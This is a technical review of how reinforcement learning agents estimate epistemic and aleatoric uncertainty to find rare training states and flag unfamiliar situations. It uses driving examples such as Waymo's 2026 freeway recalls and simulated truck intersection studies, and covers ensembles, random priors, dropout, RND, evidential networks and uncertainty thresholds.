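# Using an agent's uncertainty to find rare training cases and to direct exploration in reinforcement learning

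## Rare states, two kinds of uncertainty, and how an agent gathers its data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error, using a numerical reward that scores the result of each decision. Researchers have applied it to board games, robots, energy management and self-driving cars. An agent learns most about the situations it meets most often, but in many tasks the situations that matter for safety are rare. One response is to have the agent estimate its uncertainty about its current situation. High uncertainty can indicate that the agent had little training in that situation, so that it or its developers can collect more data there. It can also serve as a warning that the agent's next decision may be unreliable.

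Road traffic gives an idea of how rare such situations can be. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none with a collision or an injury. The fleet gives more than half a million rides a week, or close to three million in those forty days, so there was roughly one incident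 per quarter of a million rides. The rate per freeway trip was higher, because only some rides use a freeway. Waymo spoke of "unusual circumstances" (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

Waymo cars had already met these unusual circumstances in April and May, when they drove into freeway work zones thirteen times, six times past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and seven times between traffic cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, attributes the incidents to software that failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo had updated the software on every affected car by June 29, but the incidents recurred in October. The filing does not describe how Waymo trained the software,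 so it is unclear whether a measure of uncertainty would have caught the problem. It might have helped where the software failed to recognise the zone, but software that recognises a work zone and gives it too little priority may not be uncertain at all.

### What the agent learns from

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, trained an agent to drive a 12-metre truck through an intersection in a simulator, a program that computes how the vehicles move. Once per simulated second, the agent receives a state, which consists of the position, speed and heading of the truck and of every other vehicle in view. It then picks one of three actions: stop, cruise or go. The simulator returns the next state and a reward, which is +10 for getting across, −10 for a collision or a near miss, and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state.

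Most steps bring no reward, so the agent needs to judge an action before its consequences arrive. It uses the Q-value, which is the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given state, with later rewards counting for less. In the truck study, each second of delay multiplied a reward by 0.95, so the +10 for crossing was worth about 3.6 when it was twenty seconds away.

A neural network estimates the Q-values, and training corrects each estimate using the result of the next step. Suppose the network gives "go" a value of 4. The truck rolls forward, the reward is 0, and the best action in the new state has a value of 6. This suggests the earlier estimate should have been 0 + 0.95 × 6 = 5.7, where 0.95 is the discount factor. The estimate was 1.7 too low, so training adjusts the network's weights to reduce that error.

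A transition is the record of one such step (state, action, reward, next state). The agent stores its transitions in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly by drawing a small random sample, called a mini-batch, at every training step. Hoel and colleagues used a buffer of 500,000 transitions, mini-batches of 32 and 3,000,000 training steps. Their simpler agents explored by choosing actions at random. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first 500,000 steps.

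### A good driver records few accidents

In much of machine learning, someone assembles the data before training starts. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data, because its policy determines which states it enters, and the next version of the policy is trained on those states. An untrained driving agent that acts at random crashes often, so its data contains many crashes and near misses. As its driving improves, these stop appearing in the new data.

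Real traffic has the same property. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. The lower rate is good for passengers, but it leaves less than a third as many crashes to train on.

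Suppose the buffer holds 500,000 transitions and 50 of them come from one rare situation, such as a car running a red light. A mini-batch of 32 then contains 32 × 50 / 500,000 = 0.0032 such transitions on average, or about one every 312 batches. In the batches between, every update fits the network to ordinary driving. Because the network uses the same weights for all situations, those updates can overwrite what it had learned about red-light runners.

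If the agent trains on one batch per step and a full buffer discards its oldest entry, each transition stays for 500,000 steps and is drawn about 32 times. The 50 rare transitions account for about 1,600 of the 16 million draws in that period. If no car runs a red light during those 500,000 steps, the buffer will have no examples left.

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) described a cycle in which the agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, stops visiting the states around it, loses the records of them from its buffer, forgets the danger, and drifts back. A larger penalty does not help, because the penalty is lost when the transitions that recorded it leave the buffer. Even on a toy problem with two actions and a single number as the state, a standard Q-network kept returning to the catastrophic states for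 as long as it kept learning.

*Trial without Error* (2017) reports the same effect in the video game Pong. After an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action continued to swing between one in a billion and three in ten. Another agent, trained behind a filter that blocked catastrophic actions, still attempted one about once every hundred episodes. Removing the randomness from its choices did not lower that rate, but switching off learning did, which points to forgetting as the cause. These were small agents playing simple games a decade ago, and a larger network may forget less. But the sampling arithmetic is the same for any network trained on even draws from a buffer.

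As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues proposed a second network, a "fear model", which predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The agent subtracts that probability, multiplied by a weight, from the value it is learning. The fear model has a separate, permanent store of states that came shortly before a catastrophe, and half of every batch it trains on comes from that store. Fifty records that would otherwise supply one example in every 312 batches thus supply half of every batch. On the toy problems the agents learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely, and in the Atari game Asteroids they scored higher with fewer catastrophes. But the fear model learns from catastrophes that have already happened, so it has no examples from kinds of situation the agent has never been in.

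### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A Q-network outputs a Q-value for any state, even one unlike those it was trained on, and the Q-value alone does not show whether it is a guess. To detect unfamiliar states, an agent also needs a separate measure of the right kind of uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it. In the truck simulator, the crossing cars travelled at up to 15 metres per second during training. If the trained agent then meets a car travelling at 25 metres per second, in full view, it is uncertain because it has never seen a car that fast. Anyone who had seen fast cars before would find the outcome of each action close to predictable. Enough training episodes with speeding cars would remove the agent's uncertainty.

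Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and more data cannot reduce it. The standard example is a side road behind a building, from which a car may or may not emerge. Suppose a car emerges one time in ten, and a truck that always goes collects +10 when the road is clear and −10 when it is not. Ignoring the discount for delay, "go" is worth 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. After 100 passes the agent knows that average to within about 0.6, and after 10,000 passes to within about 0.06. This shrinking margin is the epistemic uncertainty. The standard deviation stays at 6 however many passes the agent makes, because it still cannot see behind the building.

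*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) traces aleatoric uncertainty to information lost in measuring the world, so better sensing, such as a camera on the corner, can remove some of the uncertainty that more driving cannot. Researchers do not all classify the sources of uncertainty in the same way. The survey counts sensor noise as aleatoric, whereas *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists inaccurate measurements among the sources of epistemic uncertainty. For data collection, a workable test is whether more records of the same kind, from the same sensors, would reduce the uncertainty.

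### Rare, out of distribution, hard, dangerous

The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often each occurs. A rare state, or edge case, can occur in the training environment but seldom or never does. A situation outside the training distribution is called out of distribution. A car travelling at 25 metres per second was out of distribution because the truck simulator never generated one during training. Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs and is then shown a picture of a bird.

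Poor coverage and unfamiliar inputs both raise epistemic uncertainty, and a high estimate alone does not show which is responsible. They need different remedies. If a situation arises in one episode out of 10,000, a million episodes will yield about a hundred examples, and the agent can also replay those examples more often. But a car travelling at 25 metres per second will never appear until somebody changes the simulator's settings. Other states are possible in the simulator but missing from the data because a competent policy never reaches them, such as a truck standing still in the middle of the junction. Exploration can supply these. Hoel and colleagues suspect that some collisions within their training distribution happened in situations that training produced so seldom that the agent's epistemic uncertainty about them stayed high.

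A case can be hard to predict without being rare, so large prediction errors are an unreliable guide to neglected cases. A common version of the replay buffer draws transitions with large errors more often. At the junction with the hidden side road, an agent that has perfectly learned the average value of 8 is still off by 2 nine times out of ten, and by 18 the tenth time. Replay by error keeps returning to that junction, though the agent has nothing left to learn there. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) shows mathematically and in experiments that this method over-samples noisy transitions. It proposes instead to rank transitions by information gain, which weighs epistemic against aleatoric uncertainty. This improved performance in toy problems and on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

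Some rare states pose no danger, such as a hot-air balloon beside the road, and need no response. Lipton and colleagues define a danger state as one from which a catastrophe is only a few steps away, and they assume that the best policy seldom or never enters one. Under that assumption, they prove that an accurate fear model lowers the agent's average reward only slightly, by at most the weight on the fear penalty times the probability that the best policy is in a danger state. The assumption fits driving poorly, because on a two-lane road every oncoming car passes within a couple of metres of a head-on crash, and a good driver goes through this many times in an ordinary trip. These moments are dangerous but familiar, so an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which measures missing experience, should stay low in them. The agent needs a separate measure of how severe the harm could be.

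### Reasons to approach and reasons to stay away

Suppose an agent at a junction estimates the value of "go" at 5, with a plausible range of 1 to 9, and the value of "stop" at 3, with a plausible range of 2.5 to 3.5. An optimistic agent judges each option by its highest plausible value, so it compares 9 with 3.5 and goes. A pessimistic agent with the same estimates uses the lowest plausible values, so it compares 1 with 2.5 and stops.

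Each rule has a drawback. The optimistic agent learns the value of "go" by trying it, but if that value is 1, the attempt may end in a collision. The pessimistic agent avoids the collision by stopping, so its range for "go" stays as wide as before. It will therefore stop at this junction every time, even if the true value of "go" is 8.

Hoel and colleagues recommend two uses of epistemic uncertainty. A trained agent can switch to a fallback action, such as braking, when its uncertainty passes a limit, and developers can train it further on states where its uncertainty is high. The two uses are compatible as long as the agent learns in a simulator, where a crash does no harm, and acts cautiously on the road. They conflict when the simulator lacks the relevant situation or when the agent has to learn in the real world. *Trial without Error* points out that an ordinary agent learns to avoid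 a catastrophic action only after trying it, so it cannot learn a task without causing any catastrophes.

Waymo's position in November 2026 had elements of both. Its freeway restrictions in California remain until it shows regulators that its cars detect construction zones and respond to them safely. Passengers no longer ride on freeways without a driver. Sataua reports that the company is still testing there with specialists behind the wheel, so its cars can encounter closed lanes while a person is ready to take over.

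## How an agent estimates what it does not know

When the unknown is a single number, an agent can compute its epistemic uncertainty exactly. Suppose it wants to know the average reward for pulling out at one junction. Before the first attempt, its belief about that average is a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance 1. Each attempt returns the true average plus random noise with variance 0.1. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) reviews the standard formula for updating such a belief. Here, the variance after n attempts is 1 / (1/1 + n/0.1), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + 10n).

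One observation reduces the variance from 1 to 1/11, or 0.091, and ten reduce it to 1/101, or 0.0099. The outcome noise stays at 0.1 because observations do not change how random the junction is. The variance of the next outcome is the sum of the two, so between the first and tenth observations it falls only from 0.191 to 0.110. An agent that tracked only this sum could not tell that it had almost nothing left to learn.

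The calculation is exact for linear models with Gaussian noise, but it does not apply to neural networks. Researchers have developed several approximations, which differ a good deal in how much computation they require and when they fail.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process applies the same calculation to a whole function, such as the Q-value at every possible state. It needs a kernel, a formula for how similar the values at two states should be. A common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the states and ℓ, the length scale, sets how far an observation's influence extends.

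The agent stores its data and computes the variance when a new state x arrives. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance at x as k(x,x) − k(x,X) K⁻¹ k(X,x). The first term is the variance before any data. The second is the part that the stored states X account for, and K is a table of the kernel values between every pair of them. With a single noise-free observation and a starting variance of 1, the formula reduces to 1 − k², where k is the kernel value between x and the observed state. If the observed car was travelling at 15 metres per second and the length scale is 5, a car at 17 metres per second has a variance of 0.15. A car at 25 has a variance of 0.98, nearly as high as if the agent had no data.

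The observed rewards do not appear in the formula, so the variance depends on where the agent has collected data, not on the rewards it received there. The formula also requires a lot of memory and computation. For a replay buffer of 500,000 transitions, K has 250 billion entries and takes up about a terabyte, and inverting it by standard methods takes on the order of 10¹⁷ operations.

The variance also depends heavily on the kernel. Increasing the length scale from 5 to 20 reduces the variance for the car at 25 metres per second from 0.98 to 0.22. Someone who knows the task may be able to choose a sensible length scale for speeds, but choosing one for camera images is much harder because two pictures of the same junction can differ in almost every pixel.

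### Ensembles and random priors

Most deep reinforcement learning agents that estimate the uncertainty of their Q-values use an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. In a bootstrapped ensemble, each network also trains on a different random sample of the data. Training brings the networks' estimates close together where data are plentiful, but where data are missing, each estimate depends on the network's starting weights and how it extrapolates. At a new state, the agent runs every network and uses the spread of their estimates as its measure of uncertainty.

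In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020), a forerunner of the truck study, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg trained ten networks to drive a simulated car. At the start of each episode, the agent picked one network at random and took the actions that network assigned the highest value until the episode ended. Each transition went into each network's replay buffer with probability one half, and each network trained on its own buffer.

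They measured uncertainty with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the networks' Q-values divided by their mean. If four networks value an action at 5.8, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.1, the ratio is 0.02. If they value it at 2, 5, 7 and 10, the mean is still 6 but the ratio is 0.49. Dividing by the mean puts large and small Q-values on a common scale, but the ratio becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, even if the networks agree fairly well.

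An ensemble can also have a small spread where it has no data. Osband and colleagues give the example of an agent that has not yet received any reward. Every training target is zero, so all the networks may learn to output zero everywhere. The spread is then zero even at states the agent has never visited, where it should be largest.

Their remedy is to add a fixed random function, called a prior, to each network. In the notation of Hoel and colleagues, the Q-value of member k is

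Q_k(s,a) = f(s,a;θ_k) + βp(s,a;θ̂_k)

Here f is an ordinary network with trainable weights θ_k. The prior p has the same architecture, but its weights θ̂_k keep their random starting values. The number β scales the prior, and training adjusts f until the sum f + βp fits the data.

Suppose two members are trained on a state whose value is 4. Their priors output +1 and −2 there, so their trainable parts learn to output 3 and 6, and both sums equal 4. At a state outside the data, the priors output −1.5 and +2.5. If the trainable parts still output 3 and 6, the sums are 1.5 and 8.5. The members disagree because the data didn't train either network to cancel its prior at that state.

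Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure is exact for linear models with Gaussian noise, if each member trains on its own noisy copy of the data with a suitable penalty on large corrections. In the junction example, each member's estimate after one observation is one eleventh of its prior value plus ten elevenths of its noisy copy of the observation. The variance across members is (1/11)² × 1 + (10/11)² × 0.1, or 0.091, which matches the exact answer.

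No such proof exists for deep networks, and the shape of the prior matters. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, fitted a curve to several clusters of data points with gaps between them. Neither a plain ensemble of ten networks nor ten networks with standard random priors stayed uncertain in the gaps. The standard priors were close to straight lines, so training that cancels them at the clusters on either side of a gap also largely cancels them inside it. When the researchers replaced these priors with sums of random cosine waves, which approximate a Gaussian process, uncertainty grew with distance from the data. Such gaps matter for rare states because an agent may have plenty of data on empty roads and on heavy traffic but very little on anything in between. However, the cosine waves need a length scale, so the developer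 again has to decide how similar two states are.

An ensemble of ten members with prior networks keeps twenty networks in memory and trains ten of them. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) proposes a single network to avoid the extra memory and training. It places the prior on the process that generates the data, not on the network's weights.

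### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not rely too much on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. The agent runs the same state through the network many times, with different units off each time, and compares the outputs.

*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) describes a version in which each pass produces a mean and a variance. The variance of the means is the epistemic estimate, and the average of the variances is the aleatoric estimate. If three passes give means of 4, 5 and 6, each with a variance of 1, the epistemic estimate is 0.67 and the aleatoric estimate is 1. The method stores only one network but needs many passes for each decision.

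Osband and colleagues object that the dropout rate does not depend on the amount of data. They prove that copying every example in the dataset any number of times leaves the spread of the optimal dropout network unchanged. At the junction, ten attempts with the same result should reduce the variance to 0.0099, but dropout would give the same spread as after one. They concede that the result is "somewhat contrived", since real data rarely consist of exact copies. A later variant tunes the dropout rate from the data, but they note that nothing guarantees how fast its estimate improves. Insensitivity to the amount of data is a serious weakness for an agent looking for situations with few examples.

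### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) measures how unfamiliar a state is without predicting anything about the task. It uses two networks that start with random weights. The target network stays frozen, and the predictor network learns to copy the target's outputs on states the agent has visited. The predictor's error at a new state is the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs, which is small near states the predictor has trained on and large elsewhere. The agent can use this error both as an exploration reward and as a warning that a state is unfamiliar.

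RND uses two networks but trains only one, and it needs two passes per state. The target network's output is fixed for each state, so random outcomes in the task do not affect the prediction error.

Researchers used random network distillation (RND) for years before anyone worked out what kind of uncertainty it measures. Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks with K outputs, half the squared error between RND's two networks, averaged over the outputs, has the same distribution as the variance within an ensemble of K + 1 networks. RND matches an exact Bayesian calculation only if the target network has a special form, which they construct. Networks of practical size learn new features of their inputs during training, while infinitely wide ones do not, so the result explains why RND works but does not guarantee that its estimate agrees with an ensemble's in a given agent.

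Osband and colleagues object that bonuses based on how often an agent has visited a state need not match its uncertainty about the best action. The objection also applies to RND. RND's predictor trains only on states, not rewards, so an unusual but harmless object such as a hot-air balloon would raise its prediction error.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) trained a network to output four numbers for every input: γ, ν, α and β. The prediction is γ. The aleatoric variance is β/(α−1), and dividing it by ν gives the epistemic variance, β/(ν(α−1)). ν works like a count of imaginary observations behind the prediction. With α = 3 and β = 0.2, the aleatoric variance is 0.1. The epistemic variance is 0.1 if ν is 1 and 0.01 if ν is 10, close to the exact values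 for the junction.

The training loss has two parts. One rewards the network for giving the observed outcomes a high probability. The other multiplies the size of each error by the network's evidence, 2ν + α, so the network learns to lower its evidence where its predictions are wrong. On nine standard datasets, the evidential network took between 0.84 and 1.18 milliseconds per prediction. Five dropout passes and an ensemble of five networks each took around three milliseconds or more, even though Amini and colleagues ran them in parallel.

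*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) showed that the first part of the loss cannot determine ν. For a given α, this part depends on ν and β only through β(1+ν)/ν. If α = 2, for example, the network can output ν = 10 with β = 0.909, or ν = 0.1 with β = 0.0909, and this part of the loss is the same for both, whatever the outcome. The first pair gives an aleatoric variance of 0.91 and an epistemic variance of 0.09, and the second gives the reverse. Only the penalty on errors favours one pair over the other, and it pushes ν down wherever there is an error, regardless of the cause.

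Meinert and colleagues repeated an experiment of Amini and colleagues, in which a network learns a cubic curve from 1,000 noisy points, fifty times with different starting weights. The final value of ν largely reflected how quickly the network had fitted each part of the curve. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, but the network's aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7. Even so, the epistemic estimate was higher outside the range of the training data, as it should be. They conclude that the method is a useful heuristic, but that only relative changes in its output are meaningful.

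*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) reports that the network cannot learn from examples in regions where its uncertainty is very high, because the training signal there shrinks to zero. Developers could collect more data on rare states where uncertainty is high and see no improvement. Adding a term to the loss restored learning in the paper's experiments.

Evidential networks for classification have a related flaw. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) shows that many of them are trained towards a target that doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Suppose there are two classes, the prior counts as one imaginary observation of each, and the developer's settings give the data a weight of 10. The target is then worth twelve imaginary observations, whether the dataset has a hundred examples or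 a million. The resulting uncertainty never falls to zero. Shen and colleagues argue that these networks are better understood as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs. They suggest training several models on resampled data and then training one evidential network to reproduce their spread, which adds back some of the computation.

Defenders of evidential learning have largely accepted the mathematical criticism of it. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, give the method a Bayesian interpretation in which the evidence is a learned count of observations. They acknowledge that it uses a single set of weights and therefore leaves out uncertainty about the weights. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models how people click on ranked results, treats evidential learning as a practical proxy. Its training method rewards the network for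 spreading belief over several explanations and stops early, before the spread collapses. A proxy may be good enough for ranking states by how urgently they need data, but it is less suitable for deciding when to stop collecting, because the estimate may not fall as the data accumulate.

### Carrying uncertainty back from future states

A driving agent can be sure about the next second but unsure about what happens after that. Suppose a truck is on a familiar road that leads to a junction it has never entered. The agent can easily predict the next state and the next reward, which is 0. But the value of driving on depends on the junction, so the agent's uncertainty estimate for the road should include its uncertainty about the junction. Otherwise the agent would detect that uncertainty only on arrival, when it might be too late to brake.

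Ordinary training may not pass an agent's uncertainty about a later state back to the state before it. Osband and colleagues consider an agent whose estimate of the later state's value is a Gaussian, say with mean 5 and variance 4. If the agent fits a second, independent Gaussian for the earlier state by minimising the squared difference between the two, the best fit has mean 5 and variance 0. The agent would then appear certain about the earlier state's value, even though that state leads only to the later one, whose value is still uncertain.

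Members of an ensemble can preserve their disagreement about later states if each learns from its own estimate of the next state. Suppose two members value a junction at 2 and 10. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no reward on the road to the junction, they learn values of 1.9 and 9.5 for the road. If they learned from their average estimate of 6 instead, both would value the road at 5.7 and no longer disagree about it.

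Random priors complicate this because, as Diaz-Bone and colleagues point out, the trainable part of each network has to learn from an altered reward, r + γg(s′,a′) − g(s,a), where g is the prior and γ is here the discount factor. If the true reward is 0, γ is 0.95, and the prior is 1.5 now and −1 at the next step, the altered reward is −2.45. These false rewards add noise that accumulates over successive steps. The researchers instead train separate networks to estimate the average value, cancel the prior at visited states, and carry the remaining uncertainty back to earlier states. In a simulated task of swinging up a pole on a cart, this made uncertainty a better indicator of both unfamiliar states and errors in the estimated value.

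O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, compute the uncertainty directly. Their uncertainty Bellman equation has the same structure as the ordinary Bellman equation, the rule behind the Q-value updates in the truck study:

u(s,a) = l(s,a) + Σ π(a′|s′) P(s′|s,a) u(s′,a′)

The term l is the local uncertainty, which comes from limited data about this step's reward and next state. The sum averages the uncertainty over possible next states and actions, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. The solution is provably never smaller than the true variance of the Q-value, assuming that the agent does not return to the same state within an episode and that average rewards lie within known limits.

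The equation adds variances because adding standard deviations would overstate the total uncertainty. If a route has ten steps with independent rewards, and the agent's estimate of each reward has a variance of 0.01, the total variance is 0.1 and the standard deviation of the total is 0.32. Many exploration methods instead give each step a bonus in proportion to its standard deviation, which is 0.1, so the bonuses add up to 1 over ten steps, about three times too much. O'Donoghue and colleagues compared such a route with a single-step alternative that was equally uncertain. An agent using bonuses would have to take the long route ten times as often before the two looked equally uncertain. In their simulations, this agent took far longer to discover that the short route was better.

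The uncertainty Bellman equation can still overestimate epistemic variance when the next state is random. Suppose an agent has a known 50% chance of reaching a state whose value has an epistemic variance of 25, and otherwise reaches a state whose value it knows. The average of the two values has a variance of 0.5² × 25, or 6.25. The equation multiplies 25 by 0.5 only once and gives 12.5.

*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) subtracts this excess from the local uncertainty and proves that the result is exact under similar assumptions. In the example, the local term becomes −6.25, and the total is −6.25 + 12.5 = 6.25. The local term can be negative because it corrects for the excess that the rest of the equation adds. In the paper's own small example, an earlier version of the equation gave a variance of 21.3 where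 the true value was 15.7. The two versions agree when both the environment and the policy are deterministic. The proof covers tasks with a finite number of states, and the paper uses an approximation for larger ones.

### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement between ensemble members cannot reveal a mistake they all make. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show this with a curve that oscillates sharply on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. Training favours smooth functions, so every member of an ensemble missed the oscillations in much the same way. Their epistemic estimate was low on the left, although they were all wrong. The networks also fitted their own errors as noise, so the aleatoric estimate was too high. An agent guided by these estimates would have no reason to collect more data on the left, where it needed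 them most.

Standard ensembles also miss part of the disagreement they could measure, because their members train on the same data. Their spread reflects random starting weights and the order of the examples, but not how much the predictions would change with a different dataset of the same size. To measure both, Jiménez and colleagues generated twenty datasets and trained ten networks on each. The variance across all 200 networks was larger than an ordinary ensemble of ten indicated. Even bootstrapped ensembles, which resample the data, underestimated it. The researchers recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for shared errors separately, on held-out data or with experts' help.

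Methods that measure distance inside the network can fail in another way. Jiménez and colleagues describe several that compare a new input's internal features with those of the training data, which takes only one pass through the network. But training doesn't require a network to preserve details that made no difference. If no lane in the training data was ever closed, a row of traffic cones never affected the outcome, and the network may compute nearly the same features for a closed lane as for an open one. The distance is then small, so the method treats the closed lane as familiar. Ensembles whose members share most of their layers have the same weakness. Separately trained networks may discard different details, but this isn't guaranteed.

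### Separating the two uncertainties

When several models predict which of a set of outcomes will happen, the usual measure of their epistemic uncertainty is mutual information. It is calculated from entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation. The entropy of the models' average prediction is the total uncertainty, and the average of their individual entropies is the aleatoric part. The total minus the aleatoric part is the mutual information, or epistemic part.

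Suppose two models predict whether a car will emerge from a side road. If both give a 50% chance, their average prediction is also 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, and subtracting this from the entropy of the average gives a disagreement of 0 bits. If one model gives a 100% chance and the other gives 0%, the average is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit. More data would settle the question only in the second case.

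For Q-values, an ensemble can do the same with variances if each member predicts a range of possible rewards rather than just an average. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* gives the formula. Suppose one member predicts a low outcome of 2 and a high one of 10, and another predicts 4 and 12. The epistemic part is the variance between members at each level, which is 1 because they differ by 2 at both. Averaging the two members at each level gives 3 and 11, and the variance of these averages, 16, is the aleatoric part. The two parts add up to 17, the variance of all four numbers.

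These formulas always produce two numbers, but critics doubt that the numbers measure different things. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites an experiment in which the two estimates from an image-recognition ensemble were almost perfectly correlated. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the rank correlation reached 91% for one Bayesian method. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* notes that some correlation is expected, because noisy situations are often also rare, but that it should still be low.

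Christensen and colleagues found part of the explanation in the formula. If one of two models is certain that no car will come and the other puts the chance at 10%, the total uncertainty is 0.29 bits, of which 0.23 count as aleatoric and 0.05 as epistemic. No other pair of predictions with the same total could give a larger epistemic share. When models are confident, the epistemic part is therefore always the smaller one. Larger networks tend to be more confident, and in the paper's image experiments the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest. Those networks were still better at detecting unfamiliar images, so the estimate can be useful even when the epistemic share shrinks. Adding members to the ensemble raised the epistemic share and improved detection, but required more computation.

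Other papers try to build a better separation of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty into the model. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports a rank correlation of only 0.149 between its two estimates. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) responds to a proof that no calculation on a model's final prediction can tell the two kinds apart. It learns each estimate with its own set of parameters and trains the aleatoric one against an outside measure of ambiguity. In one set of runs, the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.2, but the epistemic estimate's correlation with the model's errors was below 0.03. A low correlation between the estimates is weak evidence that either is right, because two sets of random numbers would also be uncorrelated.

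*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows that a model trained on one outcome per input cannot separate the two uncertainties without further assumptions, and proposes training instead on pairs of independent outcomes from the same input. The model predicts the first outcome, receives it, and then predicts the second. If the model has learned that a car emerges one time in ten, a first outcome in which a car emerges does not change its second prediction. If it has learned nothing about the probability, its prediction might rise from one half to two thirds, and the size of that change measures its epistemic uncertainty. Such pairs are hard to collect on the road because real traffic never repeats a situation exactly. Developers can generate as many as they want with a simulator that can save a state and restart from it with fresh randomness.

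## Flagging rare situations with a trained agent's uncertainty

Using an uncertainty estimate as a warning requires a threshold above which the agent flags a situation. The agent will flag situations it handles well if the threshold is too low, and fail in situations it didn't flag if the threshold is too high. Hoel and colleagues examined this choice in three driving studies from 2020 and 2021.

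### A threshold for an intersection

In the intersection study, Hoel and colleagues' ten-network ensemble agent had to get past one to four other vehicles with target speeds of 8 to 12 metres per second. A quarter of these vehicles stopped at the intersection, and the rest drove through whatever the agent did. The agent chose four times a second whether to take the right of way, give way or follow another vehicle. It received +1 for reaching the far side, −1 for a collision and small deductions for jerky driving, so its Q-values lay roughly between −1 and 1.

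The measure of uncertainty was the coefficient of variation (c_v) of the Q-values, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. If five networks value an action at 0.82, 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.78, the standard deviation is 0.014, the mean is 0.80, and c_v is about 0.02. If they value it at 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.4, c_v is about 0.85.

To choose a threshold between such cases, Hoel and colleagues ran the agent through 100 test episodes, generated in the same way as the training episodes, and recorded c_v for each action it chose. After about a million training steps, c_v averaged around 0.04, and 99% of the values were below 0.15. They set the threshold at 0.2, slightly above nearly all the values from this familiar traffic.

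The trained agent discards every action with a c_v above 0.2 and picks the remaining action with the highest average Q-value. If none remain, it falls back on giving way, with braking of up to 10 metres per second squared (the normal limit is 5) and no limit on jerk.

Without the threshold, the fully trained agent occasionally collided in the test episodes. In one collision it braked too late to stop, and c_v rose well above its usual level as it did so. With the threshold, the agent braked in time and also avoided every other collision in the test episodes. However, a hundred episodes is a small sample. An agent that collides in 3% of its crossings would still have about a 5% chance of completing a hundred without a collision.

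The threshold also produces some false flags. Fewer than 1% of the agent's decisions in familiar traffic exceeded it, but a ten-second crossing contains forty decisions. If each decision independently had a 1% chance of being flagged, a third of these crossings would include at least one flag. Flags probably cluster, which would lower that share.

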